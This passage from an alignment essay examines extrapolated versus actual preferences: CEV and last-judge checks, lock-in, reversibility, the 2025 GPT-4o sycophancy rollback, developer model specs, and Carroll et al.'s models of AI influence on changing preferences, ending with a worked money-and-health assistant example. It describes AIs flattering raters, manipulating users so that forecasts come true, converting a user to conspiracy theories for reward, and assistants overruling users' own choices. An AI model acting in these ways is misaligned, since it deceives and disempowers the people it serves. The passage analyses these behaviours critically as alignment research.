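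Yudkowsky did not decide whether CEV needs a last judge. His general rule was to trust nothing until he had seen it work better than he did, so he wanted evidence that the AI was significantly better than its programmers at checking whether such an AI works sensibly. He hoped a developed theory would show what verification was enough, and he warned that a last judge would be hard to set up safely.

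### What the judge may miss

Cederborg argues in *The proposal to add a "Last Judge" to an AI* that adding a judge does not remove the need to examine what the AI is aiming at. His judge is an extrapolated person with an off switch, but some of his objections also apply to a living judge. The switch may fail. Reckless people who are sure of their goal may remove it. Sensible people may also disable it if it keeps stopping the AI, because they conclude it is broken and fear a rival is about to launch something worse.

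He also describes a failure specific to extrapolated judges. Suppose the designers misunderstand what a human mind is, so the extrapolation starts from something slightly different from the person they chose. The resulting mind is intelligent enough to recognize the mistake and see that the AI's goal is bad. But it also knows that it wasn't derived from a human, and it is so uncomfortable vetoing a human decision that it lets the launch go ahead. The living person doesn't object because she hasn't noticed the flaw, and neither does the AI, because its goal consists of the flawed definitions.

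This story is contrived, and Cederborg offers it as only one of many ways to fail. He argues more generally that the designers may build the same mistaken assumption into both the AI's goal and the judge who is supposed to check it. He compares the judge to a seatbelt, which helps a careful driver but endangers one who thinks it makes crashes harmless. In *A short summary of what I have been posting about*, he adds that designers could attach a last judge to AIs with many different goals, so having one does little to help them choose a goal.

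The earlier figures support him. If the procedure is right in a proportion p of cases and the judge is as accurate as the fair reviewers, the expected value is

90p − 200(1 − p) = 290p − 200.

This is positive only if p is above about 0.69. A judge who catches four out of five bad results can make a procedure worth using if it is right nine times out of ten, but not if it is right only two times out of three. The designers still need to study the procedure to find out how often it is right.

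### A vote by the extrapolated contributors

Arbital also considers a case in which the extrapolation works perfectly and the result is still terrible. Perhaps 90 per cent of people, however carefully extrapolated, would want a world in which they had rights but could create artificial people and hurt them. The people who built and paid for the AI would have helped create a world they would always have opposed. Arbital proposes giving them a limited veto.

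1. The AI extrapolates what everyone on Earth would want.

2. It separately extrapolates the people who contributed to the project, weighted by their contributions. Their extrapolated selves can accept or reject the first result but cannot amend it.

3. If they reject it, the AI extrapolates everyone again. This time it leaves out any part of a person's decision-making that would ignore other people's wishes and welfare if it had unchecked power.

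4. The contributors' extrapolated selves vote on this fallback. If they reject it too, the AI shuts down safely and the designers reconsider.

The AI has to remove strategic thinking from each stage. Otherwise the contributors might reject an acceptable result because they preferred the fallback, and everyone else might change what they asked for to pass the vote. Arbital defends the fallback as a kind of poetic justice. Someone who thinks the powerful may act without regard for others has no good complaint if the contributors leave out that part of that person. Fairness also doesn't oblige people to run something they would regret having built.

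A vote by the extrapolated contributors is better than a living judge at approving good results that look strange, because the voters could follow reasoning that no living person could. It is worse at catching faults in the extrapolation, because the voters are extrapolated too. It also gives a small group a veto because they contributed money and work.

A designer could require both the judge and the vote to approve a result. If each were as accurate as the fair reviewers and they made their mistakes independently, this would raise the expected value from 61 to about 69. But if they missed the same bad results and rejected different good ones, the expected value would fall to 52. A second check helps only if it can catch faults that the first one misses, and a vote by extrapolated people does little to check an extrapolated judge.

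### Forbidding more easily than commanding

Yudkowsky proposes that an AI should need less support from people's extrapolated wishes to forbid something than to command it. This rule limits how the AI uses a result after it has passed the checks. The AI needs more agreement to steer people towards a more specific future, but less agreement to prevent a more specific one. When what it prevents is more specific, it can also count warnings from more distant future selves. Distance, spread and muddle in the extrapolation all weaken support for a command faster than support for a prohibition.

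He gave no formula, but suppose each step of distance halves the weight of a command and reduces the weight of a prohibition by only a tenth. After five steps, a command has 3 per cent of its original weight and a prohibition has 59 per cent. A very distant version of Ana could still stop the AI from selling her house, but would have little power to make it send her travelling.

Prohibitions suit designers who want to avoid permanent mistakes, because they usually leave people where they were and able to choose again. But forbidding a vaccine during an epidemic can kill people, and even a prohibition that looks harmless overrules anyone who wanted to do the forbidden thing.

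Yudkowsky says he changed his mind about the rule within two days. If the AI needs broad agreement before it does anything new, it may also need broad agreement to drop that requirement, which he noted would make the requirement almost impossible to remove. People could then be stuck with whatever the programmers first wrote. He decided that the rule belonged mainly in a society that people might later choose to live in, and that the first procedure should include it only if it did not make improvement too difficult.

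### Whether CEV contains its own exit

Yudkowsky cared so much about being able to change the procedure because he saw it as a way out of CEV. Other proposals gave an AI a short list of moral principles, and he complained that their inventors never asked what would happen if the list was wrong. Under CEV, if people's extrapolated selves did not want the AI to act on extrapolated wishes, it would replace itself with something they preferred or shut down in an orderly way. The AI would also try to predict people's regrets, so that "if we predictably scream later, the rules change now". He did not have to add the way out separately, because it follows from doing what people would want.

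Letting the extrapolated people ask for a different procedure is an advantage over a fixed list, but whether it works depends on what has gone wrong. Suppose the programmers model each person well but forget to let them talk to one another. The extrapolated people can notice the omission and ask for a better procedure, which the AI then adopts.

If the procedure includes Carlsmith's novel, which turns its readers into egoists, the former altruists will say no when the AI asks the extrapolated people whether to replace the procedure, because they believe the novel taught them the truth. In the extreme case of the potted plant, the extrapolated person can't answer at all.

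A designer might try to prevent this by requiring the extrapolated people to approve of the procedure that produced them. Cederborg points out that this requirement could make matters worse, since some possible minds would approve of a procedure precisely because it produced them. The requirement favours these minds and excludes anyone who understands the procedure's flaws well enough to reject it.

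The exit corrects mistakes that leave the extrapolated people's judgement intact, but not those that damage it. Screaming by actual people does not reliably open it either. Yudkowsky said that their present decisions would count for something, but that the predicted horror of their future selves could outweigh them. As a further safeguard, he planned to trust a design only as far as he had seen it work. But he thought the programmers must eventually set the AI irrevocably in motion and play no further special part. From then on, the exit would depend on the extrapolation it was supposed to correct.

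### Adopting the result in stages

The designers could avoid a single irrevocable launch by first letting the AI act on extrapolated preferences in one town, or about one kind of decision, and extending its powers only if the people affected were satisfied. They could also set a date on which its authority would end unless people renewed it.

Trials like these catch mistakes that nobody noticed on paper. If Ana's town tried the AI that changed her spending but not her hours, its residents would soon notice that they were overworked and had no savings. Gradual adoption also reduces the risk that people reject a good result because it shocks them. Yudkowsky imagined showing the Americans of 1800 the end result of two centuries of change without the steps between, so they had to take it all in at once.

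A trial reveals less about faults that appear only when the AI becomes much more powerful, such as the one that turned the Greeks' world into paperclips. In his summary, Cederborg describes how an early success could mislead designers. They build a limited AI that lets people correct it, and the method works. They then give a far more powerful AI a goal they know may be bad, because they expect to be able to correct it too, but this time the method fails. If it had failed on the limited AI, they might never have built the more powerful one. Cederborg and Chi warn in *The case for more Alignment Target Analysis (ATA)* that people may not be able to make AI assistants helpful enough for studying possible goals without already committing, to some extent, to one of those goals.

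Time limits have another weakness, because whoever holds power during one term can use it to secure the next. MacAskill (2025), in *Bootstrapping to viatopia*, calls a related process "lock-in escape velocity", in which short periods of entrenchment turn into longer ones. Suppose an arrangement runs in ten-year terms, with a review at the end of each. If every review has an even chance of ending it, it has only about one chance in a thousand of surviving ten reviews. But if each term halves the chance that the next review will end it, from 1/2 to 1/4 to 1/8 and so on, it has about a 29 per cent chance of lasting for ever.

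### A standing right to undo

A right to undo the result at any time doesn't depend on anyone foreseeing the fault, since people can act when they meet it. In the first example it was worth 85, more than the check. But that figure assumed that undoing always works. If it works with probability q, and a bad result otherwise stays in place at −1,000, the expected values are

right to undo alone: 90 − 5q − 100(1 − q) = 95q − 10

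right to undo with a check first: 81 − q − 20(1 − q) = 19q + 61.

The right to undo works better than the check alone if q is above about 0.75. Using both is better still, unless q is above about 0.93, when wrongly rejecting good results does more harm than catching bad ones prevents. Designers should therefore keep the check as well unless they are very confident that people could undo a bad result.

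A result can be undone only if people notice that it is bad and still want to reverse it, the AI complies, and the harm is reparable. Ana can move her savings back from another account, but she can't recover what she spent on a trip she has already taken. Designers can make reversal easier by starting with options that leave others available. Yudkowsky gave this as a reason for extrapolating humanity together before considering a separate procedure for each person. The group could later decide to let everyone go their own way, but separate procedures could never change the rules for how they fit together.

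### Why lock-in could last

Forethought's *AGI and Lock-in* (2023), by Lukas Finnveden, Jess Riedel and Carl Shulman, argues that after the invention of artificial general intelligence (AGI), people could not rely on a bad extrapolation ending sooner or later, as bad governments usually have. They define AGI as AI that can do any task at least as well and as cheaply as any particular person. They say that a feature of the future becomes locked in when its long-run outcome was really uncertain and an event then leaves far fewer outcomes with a non-trivial chance of happening.

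They first argue that an institution could record its values in great detail in an AI and keep many copies of it. If each copy independently has a 1 per cent chance of damage, the chance that a majority are damaged is about 3 in 10,000 with three copies and less than one in two billion with eleven. One of their examples of a goal an institution could preserve this way is always doing what a particular group of people would have wanted, which amounts to an extrapolation procedure. Error correction would protect a flawed procedure just as well as a sound one, because it only keeps the copies faithful to the original.

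The institution would also have to keep acting on those values. Humans who run institutions have their own aims, but AIs could run this one instead. In case the AIs' goals drift as they learn, the institution could restart an unchanged copy to judge difficult cases, or take a majority vote among many AIs with slightly different experiences. It could even forbid philosophical inquiry that might change its values.

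Finally, the institution would have to survive the kinds of threats that have brought down past regimes, which Finnveden and colleagues say include foreign invasion, rebellion, the deaths of leaders and new technologies that favour new values. Most of these would pose little threat to an institution that already dominated the world and used AIs as soldiers and police. The evidence on how much ageing matters is mixed. They cite an argument that succession was by far the biggest source of ideological change in the communist Soviet Union and China, but also an analysis suggesting that the average dictator would stay in power only four years longer if nobody aged.

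They are confident that values could last for millions of years on Earth, since a society willing to stagnate could avoid most causes of change. They are less sure that people could align AIs with chosen values and prevent every kind of drift. They claim only that lock-in would be feasible, not that it is likely. It could also happen gradually. A government might make itself secure for a few decades, then for a few centuries, without ever deciding to fix its values permanently.

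In Forethought's *Persistent Path-Dependence* (2025), MacAskill expects the variance in how good the future might be to fall by about a third this century, mostly for reasons other than human extinction or an AI takeover. This figure is his own judgement. He finds the term "lock-in" awkward because it suggests that nobody can leave, while in some of the cases that worry him most, the people in power could change course but never do.

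A right to undo the result could become worthless if the people who hold it never want to use it. MacAskill imagines a dictatorship that designs its citizens to support it and so has no need to watch them. People might also make their own beliefs permanent, as when a zealot chooses to become forever certain of a religion. If an AI acting on extrapolated preferences also shaped what the next generation wanted, that generation could see no reason to undo the result.

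A standing right to undo needs some lock-in, because somebody has to stop later rulers from abolishing it. Finnveden and colleagues suggest that an institution might resist all change except from a few approved sources, such as democratic votes or moral reflection. The designers would still have to decide what counts as a genuine vote or as reflection, and those decisions would be among the hardest to reverse.

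### What it costs to keep options open

Waiting until people know more also rules out some options. Forethought's *Should We Lock in Post-AGI Agreements Under Uncertainty?* (2026) argues that some agreements benefit everyone only while all parties are uncertain about the future. Its companion summary, *Should we make grand deals about post-AGI outcomes?*, compares such agreements to insurance, which a homeowner can't buy after lightning has struck the house.

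Suppose two countries each have an even chance of getting all of 100 units of new wealth, and each values wealth at the square root of the amount. Without a deal, each has an expected value of 0.5 × √100 = 5. If they agree beforehand to share equally, each gets a value of √50, or about 7.1. But once the winner is known, it can get 10 by keeping everything, so it will undo the deal if it has the right to. Both countries therefore do better in expectation if they give up that right before either knows who will win.

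This is a good reason to make some binding agreements early, but a weaker reason to commit to an extrapolation procedure. The two countries know exactly what each will receive in either case, whereas people who commit to the procedure don't know the possible results, so they can't tell what they are insuring against.

Other people can also exploit a right to undo. Suppose a determined faction has a 5 per cent chance each year of persuading people to abandon a good arrangement. Over twenty years, its chance of succeeding at least once is 64 per cent. Requiring a two-thirds majority to undo anything makes the faction's task harder, but it also lets just over a third of voters protect a bad result. And while one group keeps its options open, a less patient rival may launch an AI that leaves no one able to change course.

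Designers could make a new arrangement easy to abandon in its early years and harder to abandon later. By then people would have more experience of it, so their approval would normally count for more. Their approval would count for less if the AI had spent those years changing what they approved of.

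## Applying the argument to preference-based systems

Developers of today's AI assistants face a smaller version of the choice between actual and extrapolated preferences, even though these assistants don't calculate what anyone would want after a thousand years of reflection. An answer that pleases someone now may not be the one they would be glad of next year.

### Training on ratings

In reinforcement learning from human feedback, a person picks the better of two answers that a language model has written to the same request. From many such choices, the developer trains a second model to give every answer a score r, so that

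probability that a rater prefers A to B = 1 / (1 + exp(r_B − r_A)).

The developer then adjusts the language model so that its answers earn higher scores.

Suppose people ask for comments on seriously flawed business plans, and raters choose flattering comments over frank ones 60 per cent of the time. The flattering comments score higher by ln(0.6/0.4), or about 0.4, so training makes the model more flattering. As with Nora's cake, later regret would not change the scores.

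A rating expresses an actual preference, but a very narrow one. It shows which answer someone liked on one occasion, usually before they could know how good its advice was. It can miss the same person's wish for honesty, which is also an actual preference.

OpenAI ran into this problem in April 2025 with an update to GPT-4o, then the standard model in ChatGPT. Users complained that the new version praised almost anything they wrote, and OpenAI began withdrawing it three days after the release. OpenAI said it had relied too much on short-term feedback. The update combined several changes, including a new training signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, and OpenAI believed that together they had weakened the signal that kept flattery in check. The update had done well when a small group of users tried it, although some expert testers thought the model's behaviour felt slightly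 off.

This is good evidence that immediate approval is a poor goal. It is much weaker evidence for extrapolation, because the users who complained were expressing their actual preferences, and nobody had to extrapolate those preferences to see that something was wrong. OpenAI could also restore the previous model within days. It would be harder to correct an AI that had spent people's savings or changed their medical treatment.

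### What Anthropic and OpenAI ask of their models

Developers also write down how they want their models to behave. Anthropic trains its Claude models using *Claude’s Constitution*, which describes the values the company wants them to have. Anthropic published a new version in January 2026, as Nolan (2026) reported in *Anthropic rewrites Claude’s guiding principles*.

Anthropic tells Claude to consider what people want right now, the goals behind their requests and the standards they take for granted. It also wants Claude to care about "the long-term flourishing of the user and not just their immediate interests". But users have a right to make decisions about their own lives. If a user wants a program fixed in a way Claude disagrees with, Claude can say so but should still try to fix it that way. Anthropic doesn't want Claude to be paternalistic, for example by lecturing people who haven't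 asked for moral advice or doubting their ability to make informed decisions.

Under Anthropic's constitution, Claude should encourage people to rely on it only in ways that they "would endorse on reflection". Someone who asks for code may not want to learn how to write it, but the case is different if they have said they want to improve. What a person would endorse on reflection is an extrapolated preference, though usually one so close to their actual preferences that Claude could check it by asking. Anthropic also warns Claude against assuming too much about what a user "really" wants.

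Anthropic generally prefers good judgement to strict rules, so Claude has to weigh wellbeing against autonomy in each case. A user therefore can't know exactly how much weight Claude will give to their long-term interests. Anthropic also says that training is imperfect and that Claude may not always behave as the constitution describes.

The constitution is firmer about stopping. Anthropic wants Claude to comply if the company genuinely asks it to pause, and not to undermine legitimate human oversight even when Claude is confident in its own reasoning. This resembles the rule that an AI should stop when Ana objects, whatever it concludes about her reasons. But Anthropic's rule protects the people who oversee the AI, and whether Claude stops when an ordinary user objects depends more on its judgement about autonomy.

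The October 2025 version of OpenAI's *Model Spec* starts from the company's goals, which include giving people useful models and preventing serious harm. These goals can conflict, so OpenAI instructs its models to follow a chain of command, which ranks instructions by who gave them. OpenAI's *Our approach to the Model Spec* (March 2026) explains that benefiting humanity is the company's goal, not one for models to pursue on their own, and gives human autonomy as the reason for the chain of command. A model that followed this would not use its own conclusions about what humanity would want as a reason to overrule a user.

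OpenAI also wants its models to disagree with people sometimes. The February 2025 version of the specification lets a model push back politely when a request "runs counter to the user's best interests", according to an extract in *Enterprise Sycophancy* (2026). OpenAI's *Sharing the latest Model Spec* describes a balance between users' autonomy and precautions against harm. OpenAI clarified how models should handle false or unsupported premises in August 2026, according to its *Model Release Notes* (2026). A model that points out a false premise does what Fred's helper does by telling him where the diamond is.

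"Best interests" and "flourishing" differ from extrapolated preferences, as Gabriel's distinctions show. Exercise might be good for someone who would still refuse it after years of thought. But in the ordinary cases these documents describe, the model uses judgements about either mainly to decide what to tell people, who then make the decision themselves. The danger grows when a model has access to people's bank accounts and can act on its judgement without involving them.

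### Making a forecast come true

An AI can also change what people want by talking to them. Suppose it predicts that Ana will come to prefer travel to saving. If the AI leaves her alone, there is a 60 per cent chance that she will change her mind. If it shows her pictures of beaches every evening, along with stories about people who died soon after retiring, the chance rises to 95 per cent. Suppose the AI plans for travel and earns 10 points if the plan matches what she later wants, and nothing otherwise. It can expect 6 points if it leaves her alone and 9.5 if it influences her.

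This AI would have an excellent forecasting record. Asking Ana whether she was pleased with the trip wouldn't reveal the problem, because she probably would be. A designer could show that the extra 35 percentage points came from the AI's influence by comparing her with similar people it had left alone. But the comparison would give only an average effect, and the people left alone would go without the AI's help.

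Supporters of extrapolation can reply that the forecast is irrelevant, because showing Ana beaches doesn't change what she would want under better conditions. This is a good reply if the AI extrapolates from the preferences Ana had before they met. But an AI that keeps updating its model of her will start from preferences it helped to create, while one that never updates it will ignore changes she made for her own good reasons.

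Asking permission before influencing someone helps only if they understand what they are agreeing to. Armstrong (2017), in *New circumstances, new values?*, points out that people see nothing wrong with a pleasant ten-minute conversation with someone they disagree with, but generally object to brainwashing. An AI might be able to rewrite someone's goals in such a conversation. A person who agreed to talk might expect a conversation like those they have had with other people, who could not do this. Armstrong offers no evidence that an AI could, but he argues that what people now say and choose may not cover situations they have never faced.

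### Eight ways to score a changing person

Carroll, Foote and colleagues (2024) model this problem mathematically in *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions*. In the standard model of a learning agent, the agent's actions move it between states of the world, and one fixed reward function scores each move. Their model adds the person's cognitive state, θ, which covers their preferences, beliefs and emotions. Each θ has its own reward function, R_θ, and the AI's actions can change θ as well as the world. The designer therefore has to choose which θ's reward function to use to score each step.

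In one of their examples, Bob has no interest in conspiracy theories and doesn't want an AI to show him any. If it does, he becomes a conspiracy theorist and wants more. Bob scores the first step at −100, but after his conversion he scores each further one at +100. Over H steps, the total is

−100 + 100(H − 1) = 100(H − 2).

If doing nothing is worth 0, an AI that adds up Bob's scores as he gives them will convert him whenever it plans at least three steps ahead. If it counts only his opinion at the end, it will convert him even if it plans only one step ahead, because by then he approves.

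Carroll and colleagues compare eight objectives that a designer could choose.

| Objective | Who scores each step | What it permits |
|---|---|---|
| Real-time reward | The person at that moment | Changing people so that they are easier to please |
| Final reward | The person at the end | Any influence that people end up approving of |
| Initial reward | The person at the start | Holding people to preferences they have outgrown |
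| Natural shifts reward | The person as they would have been at that moment without the AI | Influence that those versions would favour, but not helping people improve on them |
| Constrained real-time reward | The person at that moment, provided the AI doesn't alter how their preferences develop | Very little in many cases |
| Myopic reward | The person at that moment, with later steps ignored | Influence that pays off at once |
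| Privileged reward | One version that the designer considers correct | Whatever that version favours |
| ParetoUD | Every version the person could become | Only plans that no version rates below doing nothing |

Carroll and colleagues liken the usual training on ratings to final reward, because raters judge an answer after reading it. Anything in the answer that wins them over counts in its favour, including flattery or a confident tone that hides a weak argument. The method also resembles myopic reward. Planning only one step ahead removes some kinds of influence but not others, such as clickbait, which works immediately and makes users stop trusting the recommendations only later. Planning further ahead would discourage clickbait but could make converting Bob worthwhile.

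Using a person's initial preferences can lead an AI to work against later changes in that person's views, even though it sounds like a way to avoid manipulation. Suppose a therapy chatbot learns the preferences of its user, Charlie, while he still approves of unhealthy patterns of thought. It will keep encouraging them, even if he would otherwise have come to question them. Similarly, if Bob is a conspiracy theorist when an AI learns his initial preferences and he later loses interest, an AI that serves those preferences will try to convert him back.

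Carroll and colleagues class CEV as an example of privileged reward. They see nothing wrong with this objective if the designer picks a reward function that leads to good behaviour, but picking one requires judging which version of the person is right. An AI that serves that version perfectly can still make the actual person miserable. In an example adapted from the philosopher Derek Parfit, Derek's greatest ambition is to be a poet, although it wouldn't make him happy. If an AI persuades him to become one, he comes to dislike the life and scores each further step at −10. An AI that serves the version who wanted to be a poet keeps encouraging him, because that version still approves.

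ParetoUD, one of the objectives that Carroll and colleagues propose, would prevent this. It allows the AI to follow a plan only if every version of the person expects to do at least as well as if the AI did nothing. Among those plans, the AI must choose one where no version could do better without another doing worse. For Ana, taking shorter hours and spending her savings raises her extrapolated utility from 6 to 10 but lowers her actual utility from 10 to 2, so the plan fails if both versions count. Medium hours, worth 8 to both versions, would also fail because her actual utility would still drop. Taking poisoned juice away from someone who doesn't want to be poisoned should pass. For Bob, the only plan that passes is to do nothing.

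Preference scores alone are not enough to tell which influence is bad. Bob's scores could also describe someone who dreads swimming lessons but would love swimming, and many people would want an AI to encourage him. Carroll and colleagues conclude that designers may have to choose between helping only when every version of the person agrees, which often means not helping, and judging for themselves which influence is acceptable.

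Carroll and colleagues use deliberately simple examples, which show that each objective can go wrong but not how often. They also assume that the AI knows all of a person's possible reward functions and how they change. An AI with that much knowledge should do better than any real one could, so it is worrying that the difficulty remains. However, their model includes only versions of a person that they could actually become, which may leave out the extrapolated self of CEV. It also cannot directly express a person's wishes about how their own preferences should change.

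### Other targets and their costs

A designer could avoid much of this by giving the AI less to learn. Christiano distinguished ambitious value learning from a narrow kind, in which the AI learns limited aims, such as keeping a house clean or reaching a destination. A narrow system might learn that Ana wants a bill paid by Friday without learning what she wants for her retirement. People can usually see when it makes a mistake on such a task. But if one tool pays for her holiday early and another pays her rent, both may do what she asked and together leave her overdrawn. A narrow system would also order cigarettes for a smoker without mentioning the risks.

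An AI that serves many people needs a way to combine their aims. In 2010 the AI researcher Ben Goertzel proposed coherent aggregated volition, which would do this without extrapolating. The AI would look for a compact, consistent set of goals and beliefs as close as possible to the ones people already hold. People could compare the result with their present views, which they can't do with the wishes of a distant future self. But if most people shared a prejudice, the combined set would probably include it.

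Requiring a consistent ranking can also force the AI to override some of a group's actual preferences. Suppose three people disagree about whether to use some land for a park, houses or shops. The first ranks the options park, houses, shops; the second ranks them houses, shops, park; and the third ranks them shops, park, houses. Two of the three prefer the park to houses, two prefer houses to shops, and two prefer shops to the park. Any consistent ranking has to go against at least one of these majorities, so the designer must choose a procedure for combining preferences even if the AI doesn't extrapolate them.

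*Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment*, which Carroll also co-wrote, rejects the idea that an AI should satisfy either one person's preferences or everyone's combined. Preferences change and conflict between contexts, so it may be unclear what satisfying them would mean. The paper proposes that each system instead follow standards that suit its role and are agreed on by the people it affects. A general assistant would aim to be a good assistant, and a tool with a narrow job would follow the norms of that job. For example, a system that gives financial advice might have to disclose its commissions even to a customer who doesn't think to ask.

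People can read such a standard before they agree to it, and it is more informative than "what we would want if we knew more". But those affected may disagree about what a good assistant does. Some would expect it to interrupt a gambling spree, while others would want it not to interfere. Existing roles can also include bad practices. Doctors, for example, once thought it proper to hide serious diagnoses from patients. The paper recommends ways for people with different values to reach agreement, but the result depends heavily on who takes part.

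None of these proposals automatically prevents an AI from shaping what people want. *Constructive Alignment*, a 2026 paper that draws on the kind of model Carroll and colleagues introduced, treats that influence as the main thing to control. It describes preferences as having four layers: immediate wants, practical goals, a sense of identity, and lasting values. All four can change, and people often form preferences as they act. Choosing an option can make someone like it more, especially if they were unsure beforehand. The wording of a question also affects the answer, since people judge a medical treatment more favourably when they hear how many patients survive than when they hear how many die.

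The paper therefore treats alignment as controlling how preferences develop over time. Changes should be coherent and based on sound information, people should approve of them on reflection, and the AI should stay within limits on manipulation. This addresses the problem that Bob's satisfaction would hide. But whoever decides which influence is legitimate and measures it has a great deal of power over what people come to want. Requiring approval on reflection also brings back extrapolation, because the AI must predict that approval unless it waits for people to reflect. By the time they do, it may have influenced their reflection.

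According to the paper, schools and health services already shape preferences on purpose, for example to discourage smoking. People can argue about a public health campaign because they can see it, but it is harder to argue about thousands of private conversations that each change one person's preferences slightly.

*A Statistical Case Against Empirical Human–AI Alignment* (Rodemann, Garcés Arias and colleagues, 2025) argues that designers should not train an AI on observed human behaviour before release. It argues instead for starting from axioms, explicit principles that people set out in advance, such as a written constitution, because people are fairly good at stating rational principles but rather bad at following them.

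They also point to errors that don't shrink as more data is collected. For example, the people who give feedback may differ from those who don't. Suppose 60 per cent of an assistant's users want it to correct them and 40 per cent want reassurance. If 5 per cent of the first group and 20 per cent of the second rate its answers, then 1,000 users will include 30 raters who want correction and 80 who want reassurance. Only 27 per cent of the raters want correction, although most users do, and the figure would be the same with a million users.

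This is a strong argument against trusting ratings, but it doesn't show which axioms to use instead. Requiring consistent preferences would not settle whether Ana should save, and requiring her to save would take the decision away from her. Rodemann and colleagues cite a finding that the preferences people show in conversations with language models differ from those they stated earlier in a survey. The survey answers might be more considered, or the conversations might have led people to think of something new.

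Fixing axioms in advance is also a prior commitment, though a milder one than committing to CEV, because people can read the axioms. They may still not foresee what a capable AI will do with them. Rodemann and colleagues reduce this risk by also supporting changes after release, when people can see how the system behaves, and they accept evidence from observation at that stage.

### An assistant for money and health

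Marta, who is 58, gives an AI assistant access to her bank account, pharmacy records and watch, and tells it to look after her money and health. She often skips her blood pressure tablets, orders takeaway most evenings and saves very little. The assistant concludes that if Marta knew more and had more self-control, she would take the tablets, cook at home and save £300 a month.

The assistant has used several extrapolation procedures without distinguishing between them. Marta might take the tablets if she learned how much they reduce her risk of a stroke. To cook at home, she would need more energy or self-control as well as information. Whether she would save depends on how she compares her life now with her life at 75, and careful reflection might lead her either way. The assistant can explain the stroke risk and let her decide, offer to plan easy meals, and set out the arguments about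 saving without treating either answer as what she really wants.

The pharmacy's records also don't show why Marta skips the tablets. She may forget them, doubt that they work or dislike feeling dizzy. A reminder would help in the first case and information in the second, but in the third she should talk to her doctor about a different treatment. A forecast based on other 58-year-olds could show the assistant which reason is most common but not which is Marta's, so the assistant should ask her.

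Changing one habit at a time could make things worse. If the assistant blocks takeaway orders but Marta still gets home from work at nine, she may eat crisps instead of cooking. She might also lose her Thursday curry with her brother, which is the only time they see each other. The assistant should therefore show her a plan for the whole week and let her change it.

If Marta tells the assistant to stop reminding her about the tablets, it can explain its concern once and should then stop. She might have a stroke that the tablets would have prevented. This is a serious drawback of the rule, but doctors accept the same risk when a competent adult refuses treatment. An assistant that kept ordering the tablets, or hid the takeaway menu, would be overruling her choice about her own body based on a guess about what she would want on reflection.

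An unusual payment is closer to the glass of poisoned juice, because Marta may not know that she is dealing with a fraudster. Suppose that 10 of every 100 unusual payments by the assistant's users are frauds of £5,000 each, and that a warning and a one-day delay stop six of them, saving £30,000. If the delay costs £50 for each of the 90 genuine payments, or £4,500 in total, it is well worth having. Refusing all 100 payments would save another £20,000, but it would take the decision away from users, and it would be worse than the delay if losing a genuine payment cost them more than about £272 on average.

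Marta can agree to the delay beforehand. She knows what it does and how long it lasts, so her agreement means more than agreeing to whatever she would want on reflection. A fraudster might talk her into switching the delay off, so switching it off should also take a day. The delay briefly limits what she can do but leaves the final decision with her.

Marta's instruction to look after her money and health gives the assistant much less authority than it seems to. She didn't agree to a locked savings account or to sharing her watch data with an insurer. The company that runs the assistant may profit from both, so she should approve each kind of action separately and know who benefits. She also needs to know when the assistant changes, because an update could alter how it judges her interests without any new instruction from her, much as the GPT-4o update changed how ChatGPT responded to people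 who hadn't asked for a change.

Marta could easily reverse some of the assistant's actions, for example by restarting a subscription or moving money back from an ordinary savings account. But she couldn't recover medical data once the insurer had copied it, or undo the effects of months without her tablets. Keeping money accessible can mean giving up some interest. Suppose an account locked until she is 67 pays 4 per cent a year and an open one pays 3 per cent. On £10,000, the locked account earns her an extra £100 a year. But if she has a 5 per cent chance each year of needing the money and having to borrow instead, at a cost of £3,000, the lock costs her £150 a year on average. The open account is better if that chance is above about 3.3 per cent. That chance depends partly on how safe her job is, which Marta probably knows better than the assistant.

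After two years of an AI assistant's advice, a user may want different things. She might have come to enjoy cooking, or the assistant might have made her so anxious about old age that she saves every penny and stops seeing friends. Her approval wouldn't show which had happened. The assistant could keep her original instructions and show them to her each year, with a list of what it had encouraged. It could also stop making suggestions about money for a month, to see what she did without them. Neither step would prove that her new preferences were her own, but she would have a chance to notice the change and ask why it happened.

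If Marta had a stroke and could not speak, the assistant would be more justified in estimating what she would want, as it would be with other incapacitated patients. Her past remarks about risk and medical care could help her brother and her doctors. A prediction based on those remarks could also help, provided they could see which remarks it was based on. Once Marta could answer for herself, they should ask her.
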